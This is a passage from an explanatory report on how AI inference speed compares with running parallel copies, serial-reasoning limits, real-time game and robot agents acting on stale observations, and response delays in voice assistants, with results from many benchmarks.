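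McFadyen and colleagues ran a comparison that comes close to settling the practical question. They took a fixed total number of tokens and either gave all of it to one run or divided it equally among ten. Ten copies at one speed generate as many tokens by a deadline as a single copy running ten times as fast, so this amounts to a contest between copies and speed. Besides the three tests already described, they used TerminalBench, which sets tasks on a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro, which sets software engineering problems. The first two columns of results are for the largest budgets tested, from 5 million tokens on Humanity's Last Exam to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro:

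| Benchmark | One long run succeeds | At least one of ten short runs succeeds | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

With enough tokens, the ten copies did better on every benchmark, and much better on the two that involve answering questions without tools. For those tasks, a user with a generous deadline is better off buying more copies before more speed, if there is a way to recognize the right answer. The figures for ten runs assume that a right answer is always picked when any run produces one. Running a program's tests comes fairly close to that, but most medical advice has no comparable check.

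A single fast run does better than multiple copies when the deadline is short. In the 30-second example, the fast model generates 21,750 tokens in total, which is below every crossover in the table, though only just below the one for HealthBench. On the three benchmarks that involve tools, ten copies overtook one only when each could generate or read at least half a million tokens. The newer models also gained less from copies. On FrontierMath, three of the six did worse when the researchers divided their tokens among ten runs, even at the largest budget.

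Extra copies can also slow one another down if they share the same chips, and a vote has to wait for the slowest attempt. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) tested 16 to 64 attempts per problem and found that more attempts increased both accuracy and waiting time. Its method abandons unpromising attempts early. On one mathematics competition, this reached 70% accuracy in about 40% of the time ordinary voting took to reach 65%.

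Speed can also be combined with running more copies. Xiaomi advertises its 1,000-token-per-second model partly by saying that it can follow dozens of lines of reasoning in parallel and then check them, all in the time one answer used to take. With enough chips, slower copies could follow the separate lines just as well, but they may have no time left for the checking, which has to come after the attempts.

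### Problems that copies cannot divide

There is also a theoretical reason to expect that more copies can't always replace speed. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different blanks at the same time. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others, so extra people would have to wait.

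Complexity theorists model a computation as layers of simple logic gates. All the gates in a layer work at once, so the number of layers measures time and the number of gates per layer measures parallel hardware. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if, as the input size N grows, the hardware needed to solve it grows no faster than some power of N and the time no faster than some power of log N. They call all other problems inherently serial.

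The standard example of an inherently serial problem is computing the output of a given circuit, where no gate can act until the gates that feed it have finished. Most theorists believe no parallel shortcut exists, and Liu and colleagues assume this. They propose that answering mathematical questions, simulating many interacting bodies and planning a sequence of decisions are also inherently serial.

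A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so one pass contains a fixed number of serial steps, however long the problem. Reasoning tokens add more steps, because the model gets another round each time it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

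They also trained small transformers on tasks such as repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. The models needed only a few layers when they used intermediate steps, but without them they needed many layers or failed altogether. However, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a model gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the model becomes more powerful on sequential problems.

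Together these results imply that twenty copies with a thousand reasoning tokens each are not equivalent to one copy with twenty thousand. This is consistent with 2025 data that Liu and colleagues cite from four mathematics benchmarks, on which longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting with the same total number of tokens.

The theory is much less informative about any particular task. It describes how worst-case time grows with problem size, while a user has one problem of a fixed size. Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may handle most practical cases, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Li and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Lorup found that over half the reasoning on hard problems came after the answer had settled, so a long chain of tokens doesn't prove that the problem required that much sequential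 work.

A task that a transformer can't do in a single pass may still be easy to divide among copies of the model. For example, one of Li and colleagues' tasks is to work out the combined effect of a long list of shuffles. Copies could each combine two neighbouring shuffles, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, finishing a list of a thousand in ten rounds. Much difficult reasoning also consists of trying different approaches until one works, and copies can try them at the same time.

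The theory also raises doubts about diffusion language models, which are fast because they fill in many tokens at once. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, extra rounds of refinement do not let a diffusion model solve inherently serial problems. The proof is for outputs of a fixed size, so the limit may not apply to a diffusion model that writes out longer working for harder problems.

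### Thinking time as a substitute for training

Chess engines have the longest record of converting time into performance. An engine typically searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and keeps the best move found so far, which makes it an anytime algorithm. A rule of thumb among chess programmers is that doubling the thinking time adds 50 to 70 Elo points, a scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. With a 60-point advantage, an engine would score about 59% against itself with half the time. The gain shrinks as thinking time grows, because strong engines make fewer mistakes that a deeper search could correct, and more of their games end in draws.

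In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides. Hex suits the purpose because an existing program plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, so ratings can be measured against perfect play. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method that combines a network's judgement of a position with a search of possible continuations, and varied the search from 1 position to 512. Ratings rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off.

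Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. A network trained with ten times as much computation as another could match its rating with about a fifteenth of the search. Villalobos and Atkinson extended the experiment in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). At low ratings, a network trained with a tenth of the computation needed about 40 times as much search to reach the same rating. Search became more valuable at higher ratings. Near perfect play, a player needed both a well-trained network and a large search, so neither could replace the other.

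One estimate is that on most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference could reduce the training compute needed by a factor of ten. Where answers are easy to check, as with computer programs and formal proofs, the same estimate is that 100,000 to a million times as much inference could reduce it by a factor of 1,000 or more. That larger saving comes from making huge numbers of separate attempts, so it depends on running many copies of the model and hardly at all on the speed of each.

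*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measured the improvement from different techniques in a common unit, compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. For methods such as tool use, better prompts and selecting among several solutions, the paper estimated gains above 5 for most and above 20 for some.

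These estimates predate reasoning models, but two later estimates include them. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) puts the gain from the first reasoning models at around 10, with a range from 1 to 100. A comparison of two Claude models suggests that roughly half of the gain came from thinking for longer and the rest from the training that taught the models to reason. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

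Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that cutting training computation by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference computation to get the same performance. The increase is smaller in the paper's example, which uses GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. If both groups initially ran at the same speed, running the less-trained models about 14 times as fast would let them reach that score in the same time as the others.

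The amount of training computation that a speed-up is equivalent to depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model was trained with about nine times as much computation. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, a test of using tools, the smaller model gained more per token.

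Scores also stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every half-year period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, and past that number extra speed can no longer substitute for training. On most of the benchmarks, the number has grown over time, so newer models can generally use more of the reasoning that a faster service allows.

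## Acting in environments that keep moving

Traffic, an auction or a video game can change while an agent is reasoning, so the agent may reach a decision that would have been right when it started but no longer is. The longer it thinks, the more the situation can change. A mathematics problem stays the same, so the drawback of extra reasoning is only the wait.

### The paused loop and the real-time loop

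In the paused loop that most tests use, an agent's action always applies to the state the agent saw. The real-time loop moves on at a fixed interval, with a default action if the agent has none ready, so the state may have changed by the time the agent acts. For a reasoning model, the time pressure in this loop depends on how many tokens fit between updates:

tokens per update = generation speed × update interval

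Wen and colleagues measure time pressure in tokens so that their results don't depend on the hardware. When they checked this against DeepSeek's own service, each token took about 0.047 seconds, so 8,000 tokens between environment updates would take about six minutes. At 750 tokens per second, they would take less than 11 seconds. Doubling the generation speed gives the agent as many extra tokens as doubling the interval between updates. An experiment that slows the environment can therefore stand in for one with a faster model, as long as generation makes up most of the delay.

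The harm from a delay also depends on what the agent does by default while the model reasons. In Wen and colleagues' Snake game, the snake keeps going in the same direction, which can kill it, while in their cooking game the agent stands still and only loses time. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, researchers rarely specify whether a robot holds its pose, continues its last command or retreats to a safe state while the model reasons.

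### How an action becomes stale

An action is stale if it has become less useful because the situation changed after the observation it was based on. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measure an action's age from the observation to the moment the action takes effect. This age can be longer than the model's response time, because a finished response may have to wait for the next update.

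In one example, a snake moves every 667 milliseconds. The model chooses a left turn, which is safe from the snake's current position, but takes 824 milliseconds to answer. By then the snake has moved down a square, and the left turn takes it into a deadly object. An answer about 160 milliseconds sooner would presumably have been in time.

Aggarwal and Welleck give a mathematical version. Let Q(H, a) be the result an agent can expect if it takes action a after seeing the history H and plays as well as possible from then on. Let H′ be the history a moment later, if the agent has done nothing in the meantime. The action has lost value if:

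Q(H′, a) < Q(H, a)

They also count cases where the action loses some of its advantage over doing nothing, unless the loss comes only from having less time before a deadline. Something in the environment must have changed, and the recent images must contain enough evidence to choose a good action despite the delay.

A slow agent can also fail without acting at all. *RT-Safe* (2026), a test in which an agent walks through simulated traffic, separates collisions that happen while the agent is thinking from those that happen while it carries out an action based on an earlier image. Counting only arrivals in this test would miss almost all the harm. According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, agents reached their destination about as often with the world running as with it paused (94.1% and 91.3%), but they had 12.3 times as many collisions with it running, and the share of trips completed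 without any safety incident fell from 19.8% to 0.7%.

### Slowing the world down for one model

An agent may score low in a live game because it is too slow or because the game is too hard. *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck's set of 100 small visual games from October 2026, separates these causes in two ways. Each game has a counterpart with the same goal, controls and difficulty that doesn't require real-time action. In the counterpart to the rotating keyboard game, for example, the keys stay still while the agent decides. The researchers can also slow down or pause the original game's clock while the model runs at its usual speed.

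GPT-6 Astra, at the highest reasoning effort in the study, passed 9% of the live games and 66% of their counterparts. Its results on the live games improved steadily as the clock slowed. The middle column below shows how much game time passes during a ten-second response, since agents often take longer than that to choose an action:

| Game clock | Game time during a ten-second response | Games passed |
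|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 10 seconds | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 seconds | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 seconds | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 seconds | 57% |
| Paused | none | 75% |

This is strong evidence that speed causes many of the failures. Slowing the clock 64-fold recovers 48 of the 66 percentage points between live and paused play. The model, the games and the starting conditions are the same in every row, so the result can't be due to other differences between models, as it could be if a fast model were compared with a slow one.

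The pass rate improves most between the 4-fold and 16-fold slowdowns, so a modest speed-up might achieve little. Astra's Ultrafast tier generates tokens up to eight times as fast as the standard tier. If the whole delay shrank by that much, the pass rate would presumably be between 17% and 48%. The actual gain would be smaller, because faster generation does not shorten the time it takes to send and process a screenshot.

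More reasoning only helped when the model had time for it. At normal speed, Astra passed 8% of the games at low reasoning effort and 9% at the highest. With the clock slowed 64-fold, it passed 42% and 57%, and with the game paused, it passed 58% and 75%. At normal speed, the highest effort raised the average cost of an attempt from $2.76 to $4.50 and its length from 4.3 to 7.2 minutes.

Claude Opus 5.5 resembled Astra, passing 5% of the live games and 57% of the counterparts. But speed was not the main obstacle for the weakest models. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, passed 1% of the live games and only 2% of the counterparts, so making it faster would hardly have helped.

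One of the researchers also played 20 of the live games, seeing each for the first time as the models did, and won 9, taking an average of 2.2 minutes per game. This 45% win rate is five times Astra's in the live games and close to the 48% Astra reached when the games were slowed 16-fold, so that a ten-second response took up 0.6 seconds of game time. With one player and 20 games, though, the person's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. In another test, *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), people acted every 0.87 seconds on average. Astra may therefore do about as well as a person at these games once it can act about as often, although the evidence is thin.

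### The gap between very slow and paused

The 18-point difference between the 64-fold slowdown and the paused game is harder to interpret. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that some tasks stay difficult if the environment changes at all, but the two settings also differ in other ways.

In the paused setting, the game runs for 80 to 800 milliseconds after each action and the model receives three to six frames in order, while in the slowed setting it receives a single screenshot. Multiple frames show an object's direction and speed, so part of the gap may come from better information rather than the extra time. Results for GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, fit this explanation. Pausing raised its pass rate from 20.4% to 31.4% on counterparts that involve judging motion or the order of events, even though these games do not require quick action.

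The time limits may also have contributed. An attempt at the 64-fold slowdown could last six hours, or about five and a half minutes of game time. That is more than double the human player's average, but it may have been too short for some games. The study does not include a slowed run that showed the model the same series of frames, which would help separate these explanations. Astra also failed a quarter of the games when they were paused, and greater speed alone would not fix those failures.

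The gap between paused and live play also varies a lot between tests. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* cites *Embodied First Exam*, a set of tasks for agents with simulated bodies. On that test, Astra solved 23 of 54 moving tasks in paused play and 17 in real time.

### Planning too long and reacting too soon

Wen and colleagues compared two ways of using a language model in their *Real-Time Reasoning Gym*, which has three games: Snake, a road-crossing game called Freeway, and the cooking game Overcooked, in which the agent works with a scripted partner. The planning agent used DeepSeek's R1, reasoned for as long as it needed, and then carried out a series of moves. The reactive agent used the non-reasoning V3 and chose one move at every update.

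The planning agent scored 0.92 out of 1 when the games updated every 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when they updated every 4,000. In one game, the snake kept moving while the agent was still planning from an old position, and the outdated plan then steered the snake into a wall. By the formula above, generating tokens eight times faster would raise the agent's score from 0.05 to 0.92.

The reactive agent always acted on time, but it could not look far ahead. With updates every 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.89 on the easy versions of the games to 0.15 on the hard ones. In Snake, it went for the nearest food and trapped itself three moves later. Making this agent faster would have helped only if it used the extra time to think.

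*Realtime-Bench* separates a model's speed from the speed of the service running it. Tang and colleagues ran 50 games and web tasks, such as winning a live auction, under three clocks. Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused, 14% with an ordinary clock, and 30% with a clock that advanced one second per 64 tokens for every model, however long the tokens took.

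They then varied the time counted for each token, which amounts to changing the model's speed. At low effort, doubling the speed from 32 to 64 tokens per second raised the share of tasks Opus 5 completed from 30% to 44%. It completed 62% when tokens took no time.

More reasoning raised all six models' scores in this comparison when the clock was paused, but often lowered them when it was running. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from low to high improved its paused score from 42% to 58% but cut its live score from 16% to 8%. In a board game with ten seconds per move, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had information about the limit but kept rechecking coordinates. Its first move took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds, which was too long. At 150 tokens per second instead of about 120, the same reasoning would have taken about ten seconds.

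Responding quickly was not enough. Jev, a TypeSafe model that chooses among possible actions instead of writing text, answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of the tasks, compared with 36% for GPT-6 Astra. In an automated review of 2,326 failures, Tang and colleagues attributed 41% to timing, which included both poor judgement about when to act and thinking for too long.

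In games, people succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 31.7% for the best agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that the agents could interpret detailed, unfamiliar instructions more efficiently than people could. If so, the agents' disadvantage is mainly in rapid cycles of looking and acting.

### When slower models lose to weaker ones

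A strong model can rank below a weaker one when the environment keeps changing while it responds. Pan and colleagues tested this with six types of game, including Mario and Tetris. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol beat Jev in five of the six when the games paused. When they kept running, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev 13.51. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 19 seconds per response and Jev about half a second.

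StartLux 27B had the highest average score in the comparison, 16.62, and took 0.82 seconds per response. The smaller StartLux 4B took only 0.28 seconds but scored 12.22. As in the text adventures described earlier, the best choice was the most capable model that was fast enough for the task.

*Beyond Scaling* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal when models fought one another. Each model commanded troops on a map, either taking turns with unlimited time to think or playing in real time. Kimi-K2-Thinking, a Chinese reasoning model, won all its turn-based matches, but in real time it won 21% and placed 17th out of 18.

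The clearest comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length (Thinking) and one trained to answer directly (Instruct):

| Version | Turn-based matches won | Real-time matches won | Average actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 50% | 42% | 95 |
| Instruct | 23% | 73% | 492 |

GLM-4.6 came first in the real-time version, up from fourth out of 14 in the turn-based one. Li and colleagues credit its rise to the highly optimized service that ran it, which kept its reasoning from taking too long. If they are right, faster serving lifted GLM-4.6 above its rivals without any change to the model itself. But they did not run it on a slower service for comparison, and the two leaderboards had different opponents. GLM-4.6 also averaged only 178 actions per game, far fewer than the Instruct model it beat for first place, so it must have made better use of each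 action.

### Code that acts in the model's place

These results may overstate the need for a faster model, because a slow agent can be designed or trained to cope with delay. For example, the model can write a program that handles the fast part of the task. Aggarwal and Welleck normally forbade this, but in a separate experiment they let the models write code that could request screenshots and send mouse and keyboard actions. Astra's pass rate on the live games rose from 9% to 31%.

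In the rotating keyboard game, Astra's program found each moving key by comparing the screenshot with stored images, and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In a game about a safe with turning gears, its program tracked a marker on each gear, estimated the gear's speed, and released a clutch when it calculated that the marker would reach the right angle. The model did its slow reasoning in advance, while working out what the program should do.

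This only works if the model can write the program. Astra at low effort improved from 8% to 14%, and GPT-6 Luna from 1% to 5%. Astra also wrote a program to estimate a ball's speed and steer it from point to point across a tilting board, but the attempt failed. Such programs are generally hard to write when the important visual information is difficult to extract or the situation is hard to foresee.

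Wen and colleagues found a similar limit with R1. Writing code helped in Freeway, which has a simple algorithmic solution, but worked less well than choosing moves directly in Snake and Overcooked. Good play in those two games can require searching through possible moves or guessing what a partner intends, and R1 could not easily write a short program to do either.

### Two models at once

AgileThinker, designed by Wen and colleagues, runs a planning model and a reactive model side by side. The planner thinks without interruption while the game continues. Near the end of each update interval, the reactive model reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. Some speech systems also pair a slow model with a fast one.

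This recovers much of what the planning agent loses. When the time between updates shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, AgileThinker's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58, while the planner's fell from 0.92 to 0.05. It also coped better than the reactive agent with harder games, falling from 0.88 to 0.50. The advantage held in a test with real time instead of tokens, in which the games updated every six minutes:

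| Agent | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Planning | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| AgileThinker | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.89 |

The design requires running two models at the same time and choosing how many tokens the reactive one gets. With 8,000 tokens between updates, the best allowance was about 5,000 tokens in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. With an allowance of only 500, the reactive model could not use the planner's notes properly. AgileThinker therefore still needs a fairly fast model, and six minutes per move is very slow for a video game. It also needs a planner whose reasoning other software can read, which many commercial providers do not allow.

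### Training a model to watch the clock

Schneider and colleagues argue that an agent should learn for itself when to think and when to act. In November 2026 they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play Snake and Frogger (another road-crossing game) in the real-time loop. The model practises in games that keep running while it reasons, and it receives each new state as it does so, which lets it revise its choice before acting. The games start slowly, with 1,600 tokens between updates, and speed up during training.

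They added these parts one at a time. The table shows the share of the available reward that each version earned in Snake, on tasks like those in training and on a new task where the snake has to eat numbered items in order:

| Training | Familiar tasks, 200 tokens per update | Familiar tasks, 50 tokens | New task, 200 tokens | New task, 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused games only | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
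| Real-time games | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| + new states during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| + gradually faster games | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Practice in real time made the biggest difference at every level of pressure. New information during reasoning helped most when there was enough time to use it, and the gradual speed-up helped most on familiar tasks under heavier pressure. The full method did less well on the new task at 50 tokens per update, where it earned only 0.60.

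Real-time training can help a model more than a large speed-up. In a new Frogger task, the model had to cross the road and come back. The version trained on paused games won 49% of the time with 400 tokens per update and never with 50. The version trained in real time won 69% of the time with 50 tokens, more often than the other version did with eight times as many. Extra time still helped this version, which won 95% of the time with 400 tokens.

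The three versions of the model lost games for different reasons. With 50 tokens per update, the version trained on paused games lost only by failing to act in time. A third version had to answer within a fixed token limit, so it always acted in time, but it made fatal wrong moves in 76% of its games. With the full method, the model lost 19% of its games by acting too slowly and 12% by making a wrong move.

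AgileThinker did poorly in the same study, earning an average of 18% of the reward on the new tasks. This does not necessarily contradict Wen and colleagues' results. Schneider and colleagues allowed only 50 to 400 tokens between updates, which left AgileThinker's planner too little time to finish much reasoning. Wen and colleagues allowed at least 4,000 tokens and found that 500 were too few even for the reactive model alone. Both studies used only simple games.

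### Slow study between attempts

A slow model can also help a fast one before the game starts. Pan and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol as a teacher for Jev. The teacher studied Jev's failed games, returned to saved positions and tried other moves with the game paused or slowed. It then wrote short instructions, telling Jev, for example, to release the jump button before starting another jump. Jev tried draft instructions at full speed, and the researchers adopted only those that raised its score on separate validation games. Jev played later games without help from the teacher.

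After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19 on a third group of games not used for teaching or selection. Model usage fees totaled $24.39. Practice made a large difference. After one round, instructions based only on Jev's failures produced an average of 13.08, slightly below the starting score. The average was 14.14 when only the teacher practiced and 19.35 when both the teacher and Jev practiced.

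The same instructions raised StartLux 4B from 12.22 to 25.05, but they made StartLux 27B worse at two of the six games. Pan and colleagues didn't test the instructions on new types of game. The teacher also has to be able to return the environment to a saved state, which is often impossible with a physical machine or an irreversible transaction.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

In *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, Zheng, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied simulated rescues in which an agent carries valuable objects away from a fire, a flood or strong wind. The simulation runs at 30 frames per second. After the agent spends t seconds on a decision, the simulation advances t × 30 frames, rounded up, while the agent stands still. A fire lasts at most 1,500 frames, or 50 seconds.

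Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 13 seconds per decision, more than a quarter of that time. In the fire, it saved 77% of the objects' value when the world paused and 10% when the world kept moving. GPT-3.5, a much older model, needed only 2.5 seconds and fell from 65% to 44%. Across all three hazards, GPT-3.5 became the best of the ordinary language-model agents, with an average score of 0.25 out of 1.

The paper's own agent starts with a list of objects to rescue and works through it without consulting a language model before every action. Meanwhile, a model in the background checks whether the current action still makes sense. The agent also keeps a staleness score, which rises with its own movement, changes in the objects and the hazard, and the time since it made the plan. It makes a new plan when the score passes a threshold.

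This agent scored 0.44, close to the 0.49 that the best language model achieved with the world paused. The list accounts for most of the gain, since an agent that used it without the background checks scored 0.40. Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of planning by GPT-5, which by itself raised the ordinary GPT-3.5 agent's score from 0.25 to 0.35. Their latency figures leave out background thinking, so they understate how much computation the agent needs.

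### How much of the loss each method recovers

The next table compares four of these approaches with an agent that had plenty of time. The games and scoring differ, so only the figures within each row are comparable:

| Approach | Live score without it | Live score with it | Score with plenty of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by GPT-6 Astra | 9% | 31% | 75% (paused, without code) |
| AgileThinker, 4,000 tokens per update | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.92 (planning agent, 32,000 tokens) |
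| Real-time training, new Frogger task, 50 tokens per update | 0% | 69% | 95% (same training, 400 tokens) |
| Reflex-first rescue agent | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.49 (best language model, paused) |

Writing code recovered about a third of the gap, AgileThinker about three fifths, real-time training nearly three quarters and the reflex-first agent about four fifths. The code result comes from the most varied set of tasks, 100 different games, and the model had to write a suitable program for each. The other three approaches had the advantage of being designed or trained for a few particular games. Pan and colleagues' teaching doesn't fit in the table because Jev was already fast and improved by making better decisions in the same time.

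Good design and training can therefore replace a large amount of raw speed, at least in simple environments that developers know in advance. Speed still helps, since AgileThinker and the model with real-time training both improved considerably with eight times as many tokens per update. Design and training are also harder to apply outside a simulation. Schneider and colleagues' gradual speed-up, for example, requires developers to control how fast the environment moves while the model learns, which they cannot do with real traffic.

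## Live conversation by voice

In a spoken conversation, the other person keeps reacting while the assistant prepares its reply. If the reply comes too late, the person may have started talking again or taken the silence as an answer.

### The pace of human conversation

People usually leave a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015), a review of decades of measurements. Stivers and colleagues (2009) timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found average gaps ranging from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 468 in Danish. In each language, the most common gap was between 0 and 200 milliseconds.

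Other estimates of the gap between turns differ. *Human turn-taking development*, a 2025 review, cites an average of 59 milliseconds across 24 languages. *Expanded transition spaces* cites an average of 750 milliseconds between question and answer in Garrwa, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia.

People need more than 200 milliseconds to plan an utterance. In laboratory tests, they take about 600 milliseconds to start naming a picture with one word, 900 with three words, and 1,500 to begin a sentence about a simple scene. A listener who waited for silence before replying would need about 200 milliseconds to tell it from the brief closure inside a consonant such as "p" or "t", and another 350 to choose between just two prepared replies. The total is 550 milliseconds, but in the conversations Levinson and Torreira review, between 70% and 82% of speaker changes happen within 500.

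Researchers have concluded that listeners predict how a turn will end and prepare their reply before it does. One experiment recorded people's brain activity while they answered quiz questions. Some questions gave the decisive clue, such as "007", near the beginning and others at the end. Signs of speech planning appeared within half a second of the clue, even when the question continued for another second or more. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* points out that many quick replies also need little planning, because they begin with a filler or a short acknowledgement.

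In conversation, gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers, and in experiments listeners start to expect such an answer after about 600 milliseconds. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether the other person will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question, "Probably not." If people treat machines the same way, a slow assistant may seem reluctant or confused when it is only computing.

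To match the human pace, a machine would have to start speaking about 200 milliseconds after the user stops. If it began work only when the user stopped, a model generating 54 tokens per second could write about 11 tokens in that time, and one generating 750 per second could write 150, even if recognizing the question and producing the sound took no time. Neither is enough for much reasoning. The system therefore has to prepare while the user is still talking, or say something short while it thinks, as people do. It also has to tell a finished question from a pause.

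### Three models in a row

The original ChatGPT voice mode used a chain of three models, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains. One turned speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and another turned the reply into speech. The delays add up:

wait = detecting the end of the turn + recognition + start of the written reply + start of the speech + network

*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) reports that a voice pipeline running a small Llama model on a single graphics card took 1.47 seconds on average to start speaking. Users pressed a button when they had finished, so the system did not have to detect the end of their speech. A detector that waited for half a second of silence would have brought the total to about two seconds, ten times the usual gap between turns in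 human conversation.

When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it reported that its existing voice mode, a chain of separate models, had an average delay of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. GPT-4o takes in sound and produces sound directly, and OpenAI reported an average response time of 320 milliseconds and a fastest time of 232. Ganglani (2026), in *Low-Latency AI*, calls the 232-millisecond figure close to human conversational speed, though the average response was slower.

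Replacing the chain with one model also keeps information that a transcript loses. For example, "okay" can express agreement or doubt depending on how someone says it (Pike, 2026, *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*). This improvement comes from the design, so a slow single model would have it too.

The early speech-to-speech systems still took turns and used silence to decide when the user had finished. A shorter silence threshold makes the system answer sooner but also interrupt whenever the user stops to think. Running the model faster doesn't remove this tradeoff, because the system waits for silence before the model starts.

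### Thinking before speaking

The systems that answered fastest were also much weaker at reasoning. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, adapted 2,931 questions from existing text tests and put them to 12 voice systems. The questions covered competition mathematics, science, web research, long documents and factual recall. Some of the results were:

| System | Time to first response (s) | Mathematics | Average of the five subjects |
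|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi (voice) | 0.13 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash audio (voice) | 0.87 | 3.5% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o (text) | 1.04 | 10.4% | 16.5% |
| GPT-realtime (voice) | 2.69 | 6.1% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5, low effort (text) | 4.54 | 74.8% | 51.7% |
| LiveAnswer (chain using GPT-5) | 10.50 | 59.1% | 27.0% |

No voice system that started responding within 1.5 seconds scored above 11%. Lin and colleagues attribute these low scores to the design of live voice models. A text model can revise its reasoning before it answers, but a voice model has to start speaking almost at once and can't take back what it has said.

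The table also suggests a simpler explanation, that most of the gap probably comes from whether a model reasons before answering, and a smaller part from speech itself. GPT-4o had the advantage of working in text but scored only 10.4% in mathematics, and it does not reason at length before answering. GPT-5 does, even at low effort. Lin and colleagues describe their study as a diagnosis of existing systems, not a controlled experiment, so it can't settle the question.

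Extra thinking time does not always improve a voice model's answers. Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model, has a thinking mode that raised its delay from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds while its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. LiveAnswer, a system built by Lin and colleagues, gained much more by having GPT-5 do the reasoning and a faster model narrate it. It started speaking after 10.5 seconds, most of which went to speech recognition that a better system could do while the user is talking. The complete reasoning and speech took about a minute, and the narrating model introduced errors of its own.

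By 2026 voice models could reason, and users could choose how much. The Decoder's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is Google's most natural-sounding AI voice model yet* reports that switching the model from minimal to high thinking raised its score on Big Bench Audio, a test of spoken reasoning questions, from 70.5% to 95.9%, and its response time from 0.96 to 2.98 seconds. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 takes 1.12 seconds to respond at minimal effort and 2.33 seconds at high effort, and it also scores about 25 points higher with more reasoning.

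On these questions, taking one or two seconds longer to answer clearly raises scores by 25 points, and faster generation would shorten that delay. If Gemini spends all of its additional 2.02 seconds generating reasoning tokens, Astra Ultrafast's maximum speed-up of eightfold would cut that time to 0.25 seconds. The model would then give its better answers after about 1.2 seconds. The questions are much easier than competition mathematics, so the scores don't show that voice has caught up with text everywhere.

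### Listening and speaking at once

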